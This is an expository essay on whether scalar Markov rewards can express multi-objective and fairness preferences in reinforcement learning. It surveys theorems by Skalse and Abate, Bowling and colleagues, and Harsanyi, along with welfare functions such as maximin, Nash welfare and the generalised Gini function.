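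Miura proves that a vector reward with thresholds can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy visits every state and action exactly as often as an unacceptable one. The vector may need as many entries as there are unacceptable policies, which could be a very large number.

However, the two objectives in the example are the same quantity with opposite signs. Together they require the discounted number of times the agent takes a₂ to be at least 2 and at most 8. The scalar reward fails because it cannot express both a lower and an upper limit on one quantity, not because Alice cares about two different things. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fits this reading. It gives an ordering of four policies in a two-state environment that no Markov reward can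 produce. A Markov reward followed by a non-linear function can produce it, and so can a reward machine, a small automaton that records progress through a task.

### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate argue that a reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training finds, as well as make the best policy optimal, because training rarely finds the best policy in a robotics problem. They therefore treat a task as a ranking of all policies, including randomised ones.

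Their main theorem concerns rankings that depend only on a policy's expected returns on k objectives, which is the SER case. If a scalar Markov reward with the same states, actions and discount factor reproduces such a ranking, then so does some weighted sum of the k rewards, possibly with zero or negative weights. A designer therefore cannot express more of these rankings by using a scalar Markov reward that isn't a weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about combining the interests of several people.

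The proof relies on the same fact as the proofs about weighted sums, that a policy's values are linear in how often it takes each action in each state. Call these frequencies m. If two policies have the same expected return on all k objectives, they rank equally, so they must also have the same value under the scalar reward that supposedly reproduces the ranking. The scalar value can therefore change only when at least one of the k values changes. Starting from a policy that gives every action some probability, the frequencies m can shift slightly in any direction that the environment allows, so this holds for all such directions. By a standard fact of linear algebra, a linear function that stays constant whenever k others stay constant is a weighted sum of those k functions. (A constant may be left over, but it does not affect the ranking.)

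Skalse and Abate then apply the theorem to four common objectives. Each has exceptions, but in every exception the objective is effectively no longer multi-objective.

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When a Markov reward can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the most important objective, using the next one only to break ties | When the lower objectives never break a tie |
| Maximin | By the lowest of the expected returns | When the same objective is lowest under every policy |
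| Threshold counting | By how many objectives reach their thresholds | When no threshold separates any two policies |
| Constrained | By the first objective until it reaches a threshold, then by the second | When both objectives rank policies identically, every policy meets the threshold or none exceeds it |

Maximin ranks the even lottery over plans A and B above both plans. No scalar reward can express this ranking, because whatever rewards the engineer assigns to A and B, the lottery's expected reward is halfway between them and so cannot exceed both.

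Putting a very large weight on the most important objective, such as safety, does not guarantee a lexicographic ranking. Suppose two policies are equally safe and one costs a unit less. If the more expensive policy is changed so that it switches, with a tiny probability, to a third policy that is safer than both, it becomes slightly safer than the cheaper one and should rank above it. But for any fixed weight, if that probability is small enough, the weighted sum still ranks the cheaper policy higher.

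Both arguments rely on randomised policies. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in safety between them, and a large enough weight on safety will rank them all correctly. The engineer has to know roughly how small that difference is, but this is a practical obstacle. Likewise, a reward of 1 for C and 0 for A and B ranks the three pure plans correctly by maximin. The two-state example shows that restricting the problem to deterministic policies doesn't always make the preference expressible, but the theorem is strongest when randomised policies are included.

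Skalse and Abate conclude that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of this kind. That is correct by their definition, but a reward fails the definition if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, however unimportant the pair. They leave open how much a designer would lose by approximating a multi-objective task with a scalar reward, which matters more in practice than whether the match is exact.

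A second theorem in the same paper is closer to the ESR case. People often prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and economists model this caution by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that changing the step-by-step reward cannot apply such a function to the return. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each state. The final state then identifies the whole history, and a reward given there can be any function of that history.

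### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. They start with preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. Four of their conditions, or axioms, come from the classic utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

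1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery between X and Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X.
4. Continuity: if X is best, Z is worst and Y is in between, then some lottery over X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

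Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function u. Bowling and colleagues observe that we can then always construct an additive reward by giving the agent, at each step, a reward equal to the change in u. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, because u can.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·X for a single step t followed by the future X, and γ(t) for a discount factor that may differ from step to step. The axiom requires indifference (written ∼) between two lotteries:

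$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot X) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,Y \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot Y) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,X$$

In words, putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). With γ(t) = 1, the person does not mind which of two equally likely futures starts with the extra step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r with

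$$u(t\cdot X) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(X)$$

For the main step of the proof, let Y be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. Taking expected utilities on both sides of the indifference and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the equation.

The toy problem from Vamplew and Foale shows how a multi-objective preference can fail the fifth axiom. The utility is the smaller of the two reward totals, so single rewards of (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both worth 0, and the user is indifferent between them. But after a first reward of (4, 0), a second (4, 0) leaves the utility at 0, while (0, 4) raises it to 4. No discount factor can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 4. The other four axioms hold because ESR is by definition an expected utility.

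Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier split this requirement into a weaker and a stronger condition. Under the weaker one, memorylessness, the past never affects which of two futures a person prefers. The toy problem violates even this condition. Memorylessness yields a reward for each step and a multiplier on everything that comes after it. A plain sum of rewards requires the stronger condition, additivity, which lets a planner optimise each part of a run separately. Suppose a journey has two legs, with a better and a worse option for each. Someone with memoryless preferences could still prefer the two worse options together to the two better ones, but additivity rules this out.

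Pitis, Bailey and Ba showed in 2022 that a Markov reward can't always express even a plain sum of objectives if the objectives have different discount factors. Suppose an agent returns to the same state at every step and chooses between 1.5 units of one objective, discounted at 0.5, and 1 unit of another, discounted at 0.9. At the start the first option is better, by 1.5 to 1. One step later the second is better, by 0.9 to 0.75. The best action changes while the agent is in the same state, so no Markov reward on that state can make switching actions the only optimal policy.

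Constraints violate the older axioms, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small environment that has four possible histories. The preferences of a hypothetical delivery firm that wants as much profit as possible while keeping its average emissions within a cap also violate them. A slow day earns a profit of 1 with emissions exactly at the cap, a fast day earns 5 with emissions 2 units above it, and an idle day earns nothing with emissions 4 units below it.

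Taken alone, a slow day is better than a fast one because the fast day breaks the cap. An even mix of slow and idle days averages a profit of 0.5, and an even mix of fast and idle days averages 2.5. Both mixes stay within the cap, so the firm prefers the one with fast days, and this reversal violates independence.

The preferences also violate continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. The best option here is to work fast on two days out of three and stay idle on the third, which puts emissions exactly at the cap and gives an average profit of about 3.3. Always working slowly is the middle option, and always working fast is the worst. Mixing any chance of the worst option into the best one breaks the cap and makes the mixture worse than always working slowly. With no such chance, the mixture is better than always working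 slowly, so no mixture is exactly as good.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists eleven ways of specifying goals and classes eight as more expressive than a Markov reward, including constrained, lexicographic and risk-sensitive goals. It also notes that Markov rewards became standard largely because they make computation easy, and much less because of what they can express. The list is a rough guide, because it counts long-run average reward as more expressive, while *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* gives an ordering of policies that a Markov reward can produce and an average reward cannot.

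### Is it irrational to break the axioms?

A defender of scalar reward can argue that if the only preferences it cannot express are those that violate an axiom of rationality, the preferences may be at fault. Bowling and colleagues do not go that far. They list requirements without endorsing or rejecting the reward hypothesis, and they add that irrational behaviour in people does not show that their goals are irrational. The strength of the defender's argument depends on which axiom is violated.

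Temporal γ-indifference is the hardest axiom to justify because it has little to do with rationality. Someone who wants fish for dinner only after having meat for lunch violates it. So does anyone who wants two people to end up with similar totals.

Continuity is also open to doubt, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that an agent loses little by dropping it. The paper builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy the other three classic axioms but not continuity, a list of utilities represents them, and the agent prefers the list with the higher value at the first entry where the two differ. A critic of scalar reward who accepts those three axioms can therefore justify strict priorities between objectives, but not maximin over expected returns or a cap on an average.

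Shakerinava and colleagues then add an axiom called Safety First, which assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Representing such preferences takes exactly two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected utility if the outcome is safe. In sequential problems with memoryless preferences and suitable discounting, some deterministic policy that depends only on the state is still best from every starting point, as with a scalar reward. In constrained problems, by contrast, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

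The paper concedes that strict priorities may be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Taken literally, Safety First would require an agent to give up any amount of useful work to reduce the risk of disaster by one in a billion. Few people seem to have preferences like this, since they accept small risks of death to save a few minutes of travel.

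Completeness requires that a person can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent. Indifference between an apple and a banana is a judgement that they are equally good, but a person may have no judgement to make. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable at all, and mention that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. Improving one option slightly can distinguish indifference from the lack of a judgement. Someone who was indifferent should prefer the apple once a small coin is added to it. If they don't, they probably hadn't judged the two fruits equally good.

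Pareto dominance is incomplete in this way, since it leaves plans A, B and C unranked. A scalar reward always ranks them or makes them tie. A designer with incomplete preferences can still use one. In Abel and colleagues' partial orderings, Alice can leave some pairs of policies open, and a reward is acceptable if it is consistent with the comparisons she did make. But the reward also ranks or ties the pairs she left open, possibly without her noticing. With a vector reward, she can postpone those comparisons.

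Non-linear SER violates independence, and this is where the charge of irrationality is strongest. Bowling and colleagues derive from independence a condition that they find much harder to reject, called sequential consistency. It requires that a preference between two ways of continuing not change when the events leading up to them become certain. Suppose plan A has expected returns of (10, 0), plan B (0, 10) and plan C (4, 4). Someone who applies maximin to expected returns prefers a fair coin toss between A and B, which has expected returns of (5, 5), to C. Once the coin has selected A or B, however, they would rather switch to C. If they always switch, they end up with (4, 4), which is worse by their own standard than sticking to the toss.

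For a patient who will have one treatment, this is a serious objection, because only one outcome of the coin toss ever happens. The delivery firm, however, operates over many days. Its best plan on a day that might turn out to be idle is to work fast if orders arrive. The low emissions of the idle days count towards the average, so the firm has no reason to ignore them, even though the plan would seem to break the cap if a manager looked only at the busy days. Independence is therefore much more convincing for a single run than for an average over many runs that actually take place.

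### Adding past rewards to the state

Instead of criticising the preferences, a defender can change the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest including more information about the past, and Bowling and colleagues make the same suggestion for preferences that break the fifth axiom. For ESR, the relevant information is the running total of each objective. Let z be the vector of discounted rewards received so far. After each step, the designer pays the agent the change in utility:

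$$r'_t = u(\mathbf{z}_t + \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t) - u(\mathbf{z}_t)$$

These rewards are not discounted again. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, so their sum is the utility of the final totals minus a constant. Maximising the expected sum of r′ is therefore the same as maximising ESR. The new reward is scalar and additive, and it is Markov because the state includes z (and the time step, if γ is below 1).

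In the toy problem, the first payment earns the agent nothing, since the smaller total is still 0. If the running total is (4, 0), choosing (0, 4) next earns 4 and choosing (4, 0) earns 0. The agent now sees which payment came first, so it can learn to choose the opposite one. The new reward also ranks every policy by its ESR. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because those results hold the set of states fixed.

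Adding a running total of past rewards to the state makes the state space larger. Suppose an objective gives a reward of 0 or 1 at each of 20 steps. Without discounting, there are 21 possible totals, and two such objectives multiply the number of states by up to 441. With a discount factor of 0.9, every sequence of rewards leads to a different total, so a single objective has more than a million. A neural network can treat similar totals alike, so these counts overstate the difficulty, but the agent still has more to learn. Vamplew and Foale pointed out that it also has to keep receiving its rewards after training. Abel and Ho mention work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) that adds such a running total, or "stock", for goals that a plain Markov reward handles badly, such as keeping a return within a range.

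Running totals don't help with non-linear SER, because the utility function applies to an average over all the runs a policy could produce, and the totals from one run contain no information about the others. In the three-plan example, the agent makes its only decision at the start, when both totals are zero, so adding them to the state changes nothing. More generally, the enlarged problem is still a Markov decision process with a vector reward, so the main theorem of *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* still applies.

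In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a larger state can seem to solve more than it does. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Its score is the average total minus a penalty for variance in the total. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the agent does best to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and recommend a larger state. If the state includes the first number, a scalar reward can make this policy optimal.

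But the variance penalty also violates independence, and a larger state cannot fix that. With a penalty of 10, a guaranteed total of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed total of 1 scores 1, while an even chance of either scores 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. Under any scalar reward, the even chance would have to score between the two guaranteed outcomes. The larger state therefore allows a reward that makes the right policy optimal, but not one that ranks all policies correctly.

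There are two other ways to bring SER closer to scalar reward. Skalse and Abate outline a method for smooth utility functions that adjusts the policy in the direction that raises u the fastest. The chain rule gives this direction for a policy with parameters θ:

$$\nabla_\theta\, u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial V_i}\, \nabla_\theta V_i^{\pi}$$

At each moment, the agent in effect learns from a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards, with the partial derivatives of u as weights. These weights change as the policy improves, so no single scalar reward describes the whole process, and the designer has to keep estimating each objective's value separately. Skalse and Abate did not test the method, and using it for maximin would first require a smooth approximation.

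The other way is to treat a long series of runs as one run and apply the utility function to the average outcome of the series. The delivery firm could do this with a year of deliveries. The problem is then an ESR problem, so running totals are enough to turn it into a scalar one. Over a long series, the average outcome will usually be close to the expected one. But the agent has to carry its totals from one day to the next, and its decisions on a given day depend on how the earlier days turned out.

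## Arguments and proofs about fairness between several people

Suppose the two values in each plan are benefits to two people, Ruth and Sam. Plan A gives Ruth 10 and Sam nothing, plan B gives Sam 10 and Ruth nothing, and plan C gives each of them 4. Plan C never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights, so an agent that maximises a weighted sum leaves one person with nothing. Raising the weight on the neglected person can only change which of them gets nothing. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) use the same numbers in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They also describe an imaginary delivery company whose engineers increase the rewards for deliveries to places that complained, after which service gets worse elsewhere.

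Whether the sum is unfair here is partly an ethical question. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under a few modest-looking assumptions, social welfare must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. His theorem is still the best argument for using such a sum.

### Welfare functions and Lorenz dominance

Let v₁, …, vₙ be the outcomes of n people, and let v₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍ₙ₎ be the same outcomes sorted from worst to best. Four common welfare functions are

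$$\text{Sum: } \sum_i v_i \qquad\qquad \text{Maximin: } \min_i v_i$$

$$\text{Nash welfare: } \prod_i v_i \qquad\qquad \text{Generalised Gini: } \sum_k w_k\, v_{(k)}, \;\; w_1 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

The sum is the utilitarian rule. Maximin looks only at the worst-off person and is associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Nash welfare, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, requires outcomes that are not negative. In the generalised Gini function, the weights belong to positions and not to people, so Ruth has the larger weight when she is behind Sam and the smaller one when she is ahead. With Gini weights of ⅔ and ⅓, the plans score as follows:

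| Plan | Outcomes | Sum | Maximin | Nash welfare | Generalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| B | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| C | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Only the sum ranks C last. Under the Gini rule, C wins only if the worse-off person's weight is above 0.6.

Fan and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions that connects three of these rules:

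$$M_p(\mathbf{v}) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the average, which ranks plans as the sum does. It approaches Nash welfare's ranking as p approaches 0, and maximin's as p falls towards minus infinity. Plan C scores higher than A for every p below about 0.76, so a fairly mild departure from the sum can change the choice.

Much of the case against the sum rests on the Pigou–Dalton principle, which requires welfare to rise when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off person and the gap between them narrows. Such a transfer leaves the sum unchanged. It always raises the generalised Gini function, and it raises Nash welfare unless somebody still has nothing, which keeps the product at zero. It raises maximin welfare only if it helps the worst-off person.

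Lorenz dominance applies the principle without any choice of weights. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) use it in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* to narrow down the Pareto front. The Lorenz vector lists what the worst-off person has, then what the two worst-off people have together, and so on:

$$L(\mathbf{v}) = \left(v_{(1)},\; v_{(1)}+v_{(2)},\; \dots,\; v_{(1)}+\dots+v_{(n)}\right)$$

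One outcome Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector is at least as large in every entry and larger in at least one. For example, transferring 3 from the first person to the second changes (8, 0) to (5, 3) and improves the Lorenz vector from (0, 8) to (3, 8). The dominating outcome has a higher generalised Gini score whatever the weights.

The Lorenz vectors of plans A and C are (0, 10) and (4, 8), so neither plan dominates the other. C is more equal, but its total benefit is 2 units lower, so no series of transfers leads from A to C. Someone can accept the Pigou–Dalton principle and still choose A. Preferring C requires a further judgement about how much total benefit to give up for equality.

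### Paying for fairness one step at a time

Suppose Ruth and Sam face the same three plans twice. An engineer could try to make the agent fair by rewarding it each round with that round's Gini score or product. The table compares these rewards with the scores of the two people's final totals.

| Plans chosen | Totals | Gini, added up by round | Gini of totals | Product, added up by round | Product of totals |
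|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | (20, 0) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then B | (10, 10) | 6.67 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| C, then C | (8, 8) | 8 | 8 | 32 | 64 |

The agent would choose C twice, although taking turns gives both people more. It would also get the same reward for taking turns as for favouring Ruth both times.

Changing the reward for each plan would not fix this. Both rules rank the two sequences that alternate between A and B above the two that favour the same person both times, much like Alice's preference in the two-state example, which no Markov reward could express. As before, the solution is to add the running totals to the state and reward the agent with the change in welfare after each round.

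The logarithm of Nash welfare can seem to avoid the problem because it is a sum:

$$\log \prod_i v_i = \sum_i \log v_i$$

But this sum runs over people, while an additive reward must be a sum over time steps. Fan and colleagues train with this logarithmic form, adding a small constant because log 0 is undefined, but they still apply it to each person's accumulated total.

Scoring each round separately and adding up the scores is sometimes right. If the benefits are meals, a double portion tomorrow doesn't make up for going hungry today, and choosing C twice may well be fairer than taking turns. The objection to step-by-step rewards holds only when later gains can compensate for earlier losses.

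### Fair chances and fair results

If the choice comes up only once, the agent cannot alternate between A and B, but it can toss a coin to choose one. By maximin, Nash welfare and the Gini function, this lottery beats plan C under SER but loses to it under ESR. Plan C scores 16 by Nash welfare and 4 by the Gini function. The lottery scores 25 and 5 under SER, but only 0 and 3.33 under ESR.

SER therefore measures the fairness of people's chances, and ESR measures the fairness of their results. Economists call these ex ante and ex post fairness. The two can rank plans in opposite orders even when the total is always the same. *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) discusses an example by Adler and Sanchirico in which one plan always gives 3 to one person and 1 to the other, while a second plan gives 4 to one of them at random and nothing to the other. The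 second plan has more equal chances, because each person's expected outcome is 2, but its results are always less equal.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning disagree about whether to use scalarised expected returns (SER) or expected scalarised returns (ESR). In *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, Mannion, Heintz and colleagues (2021) suggest that SER may suit fairness best, because a government that allocates funding makes a long series of decisions. Fan and colleagues choose ESR, because a policy can count as fair under SER even when it is unfair in every run.

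How well the average reflects what each person receives depends on whether the same people are affected each time. If Ruth and Sam go through 100 coin tosses, each has an expected total of 500 with a standard deviation of only 50, so the average is close to what they receive. If every run involves a different pair of people, half of them get nothing, and the average across runs does not help them.

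Fair results are also harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare in every problem, even when the environment is deterministic. Their proof turns the division of indivisible goods into a reinforcement learning problem in which each state is an item and each action gives that item to one person. A nearly optimal policy would then give a nearly optimal division of the goods, which is already known to be hard to find. The SER version has an efficient solution if the policy may randomise.

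In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) state that the convex coverage set always contains a policy with the best generalised Gini score. This is true if the agent may randomise and the set includes policies that only tie for best, such as the even lottery. It is false for deterministic policies in the example of the three plans, where the set contains only A and B, which each score 3.33, while C scores 4.

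### Remembering who has already gained

Under SER, a fair policy needs no memory if it can randomise, because randomised policies without memory can reach every possible combination of expected returns, as Grand-Clément showed. Under ESR, a fair policy often needs a memory of who has gained so far, as in the toy problem from Vamplew and Foale.

Fan and colleagues show that a policy without memory can lose more welfare as the number of users, n, grows. In their example, one random user receives 1, and the agent then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 to each of the others. If it leaves out the user who already has 1, everyone ends up with 1 and the Nash welfare is 1. A policy without memory leaves out that user with probability 1/n. Otherwise, some user gets nothing, so the product of the users' rewards is zero and so is the Nash welfare. With ten users, the policy's expected Nash welfare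 is 0.1.

An agent that considers only future rewards can also make outcomes less fair while trying to be fair. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, the first person has already received 10 and the second nothing, and the agent can now give (0, 10) or (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, these future rewards score 2 and 5, so the agent would choose the equal split. That would bring the totals to (15, 5), which score 7, whereas giving (0, 10) would bring them to (10, 10), which score 10.

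If nothing is random, an agent can take turns using a clock instead of this memory, giving to Ruth in odd rounds and Sam in even ones. But it needs to know who has gained when the outcome is partly random.

Timing can matter even when the final totals are equal. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 40,000 vaccine doses to each of two countries over four months. One schedule sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then the same to the second. The other sends 10,000 a month to each country throughout. Applying maximin to the final totals gives 40,000 for both schedules. Applying it to the running totals at the end of each month and adding the results gives 60,000 for the first schedule and 100,000 for the second. A scalar additive reward can represent such monthly checks well if the state includes how much each country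 has received. Alamdari and colleagues train their agents with rewards of this kind.

They also prove that a finite memory is enough when the measure of how each person is doing takes only finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states can work it out from the history. A count that can grow forever doesn't meet these conditions, although it may cause no trouble in a run of limited length. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes letting past gains fade from memory. If they fade by 10% per step and nobody gains more than 1 at a time, no remembered total exceeds 10, however long the run. But old injustices fade too, so after 20 steps a missed turn counts for about 12% of its original value.

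### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derives the sum of utilities from people's preferences between lotteries. Mongin and Pivato state the conditions as follows.

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each person maximises the expected value of some utility function.
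2. The preferences of the social observer, whoever judges what is best for the group, satisfy the same axioms.
3. The observer respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

The theorem says that the observer's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights and possibly a constant:

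$$W(p) = a_1 U_1(p) + \dots + a_n U_n(p) + b$$

The proof has three steps. By unanimity, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility are equally good for the observer, so W depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Call this dependence F. Since every utility in the problem is an expected value, mixing two lotteries mixes both the inputs of F and its output:

$$F(\lambda \mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}) = \lambda F(\mathbf{x}) + (1-\lambda)F(\mathbf{y})$$

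Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property for all mixtures. The second half of the unanimity condition makes the weights positive.

The theorem has the uncomfortable consequence that an observer who treats Ruth and Sam alike must prefer plan A to plan C. Suppose the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so that Ruth and Sam each regard a guaranteed 5 as being as good as an even chance of 10 or nothing. Both then prefer a coin toss between A and B, with an expected utility of 5, to plan C, which gives them 4. By unanimity, the observer also prefers the coin toss. Because the observer treats Ruth and Sam alike, A and B are equally good, and by the independence axiom a lottery between them is as good as either one. Plan A is therefore as good as the coin toss, and so better than plan C.

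Anyone who ranks C above A has to reject one of these premises, and each premise looks reasonable on its own. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument than an appeal to the total alone.

The theorem does not make the weights equal. Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. The observer would expect 5 from plan A and 4 from plan C. Rawls thought that people who did not know their place in society would choose by maximin, which favours C. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) objected that Rawls's theory would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate. Under maximin, no gain to a well-off person can justify even a tiny loss to the worst-off one. This is a good objection to maximin, but it is much weaker against the Gini function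 or Nash welfare, which allow such trades if the gain is large enough.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which two people disagree. An event will decide which of them gains 20 from a project and which loses 10. Each thinks they have a 60% chance of being the one who gains, so each expects a gain of 8. Unanimity requires the observer to approve the project, although the two people support it for contradictory reasons. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities but agree on at least one choice, no observer can satisfy all the conditions.

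### Diamond's objection and the replies

Peter Diamond (1967) replied to Harsanyi in a short comment. He compared two policies that Harsanyi's observer must regard as equally good. One gives a benefit to Ruth for certain, and the other tosses a coin to decide between Ruth and Sam. Diamond argued that the coin toss is better because it gives Sam a "fair shake". A parent with one present for two children might prefer to draw lots for the same reason, an example that Mongin and Pivato take from Mark Machina.

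This preference violates the independence axiom. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fair chances conflict with the axiom. No scalar reward can express the preference, just as none could rank the even lottery above both plan A and plan B.

Diamond's objection to the sum applies equally to expected Nash welfare and to any other rule that treats people alike and judges only results. If the coin lands on heads, Ruth gets the benefit, just as she would have without the coin. If it lands on tails, Sam gets it, which is an equally good result. Mongin and Pivato point out that flipping the coin must then be exactly as good as giving Ruth the benefit outright, provided that policies with equally good results in every case are equally good. This condition is much weaker than Harsanyi's. Replacing the sum with a fairer welfare function under ESR therefore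 does not answer Diamond's objection.

Harsanyi answered that an observer should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Amartya Sen replied that this begs the question, since they disagree about what those standards are. Harsanyi's deeper answer was that a "great lottery of life" has already given everyone an equal chance of being Ruth or Sam, so a further coin toss adds no fairness. This is hard to accept, because Sam can reasonably object that an imaginary lottery over who he might have been gave him no chance of getting the present.

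Another reply is that preferring a coin toss violates sequential consistency. Once the coin has chosen Ruth, a second toss would again look fairer, so the tossing would never end. But a parent who remembers the first toss knows that Sam has had his chance. The preference is consistent as long as it takes the history into account, as the fair policies with memory do.

Utilitarians can also count unfair treatment as a harm to Sam and include it in his utility. Adding up utilities then gives Diamond's answer, but someone has to measure the harm. A reward based on the events of a run cannot measure it unless the run records the coin toss, because Sam's chances are a property of the policy and cannot be inferred from the result alone.

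### What the numbers measure

Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure how well off people are. Suppose Ruth prefers $500 for sure to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility then rises more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. The second $500 may do her less good than the first, or she may just dislike taking risks. Both explanations are consistent with the axioms, but utilitarianism is about how much good the money does. Sen concluded that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*).

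They respond by starting with an old-fashioned utilitarian who has some independent measure of welfare and ranks outcomes that involve no risk by its sum across people. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that if this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, the measure of welfare must itself be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Every other observer who satisfies the conditions must then use a weighted sum of the same measures. This closes the gap that Sen identified, but only for someone who already accepts that a utilitarian would extend the ranking this way.

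In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that the earlier utilitarians had no exact scale of well-being. Harsanyi therefore could not have confused his utilities with an established quantity, and he was free to propose a scale based on lotteries.

Another difficulty is that the weights can change whenever people's utilities do. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem to cover all possible sets of individual utilities at once, which keeps the weights fixed.

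These replies may successfully defend Harsanyi's theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, but they don't help an engineer who adds up deliveries or vaccine doses, because those quantities are neither measures of well-being nor utilities derived from choices between lotteries. The theorem supports a sum of rewards only if someone has first converted the quantities into utilities and decided how one person's units compare with another's.

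### Unequal outcomes and concave utilities

An unequal outcome is not always unfair. Plan A could be fair if it describes two patients of whom only Ruth is ill, and plan C could be unfair if it describes equal pay for two people when Sam did all the work. The welfare functions above treat people symmetrically and receive only the amounts, so they can account for need or effort only if someone adjusts the amounts beforehand. Alamdari and colleagues describe the definition of fairness as an open-ended design choice with political implications. If the benefit is a single kidney, every possible result is unequal, so fairness can depend only on each patient's chance of receiving it or on the reasons for choosing one patient.

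Maximising the sum can still favour equality if each person's utility is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Suppose that 10, 4 and 0 are amounts of some good and that a person's utility is the square root of the amount. Plan A then has a total utility of 3.16 and plan C has 4. Ruth and Sam also prefer C to the coin toss, since a certain 4 gives each of them a utility of 2, while an even chance of 10 or nothing gives an expected utility of 1.58. Harsanyi's observer therefore chooses C without any separate principle of fairness. Plan C may appeal to people largely because they read the numbers as amounts of a good, and the first few units of most goods benefit people the most.

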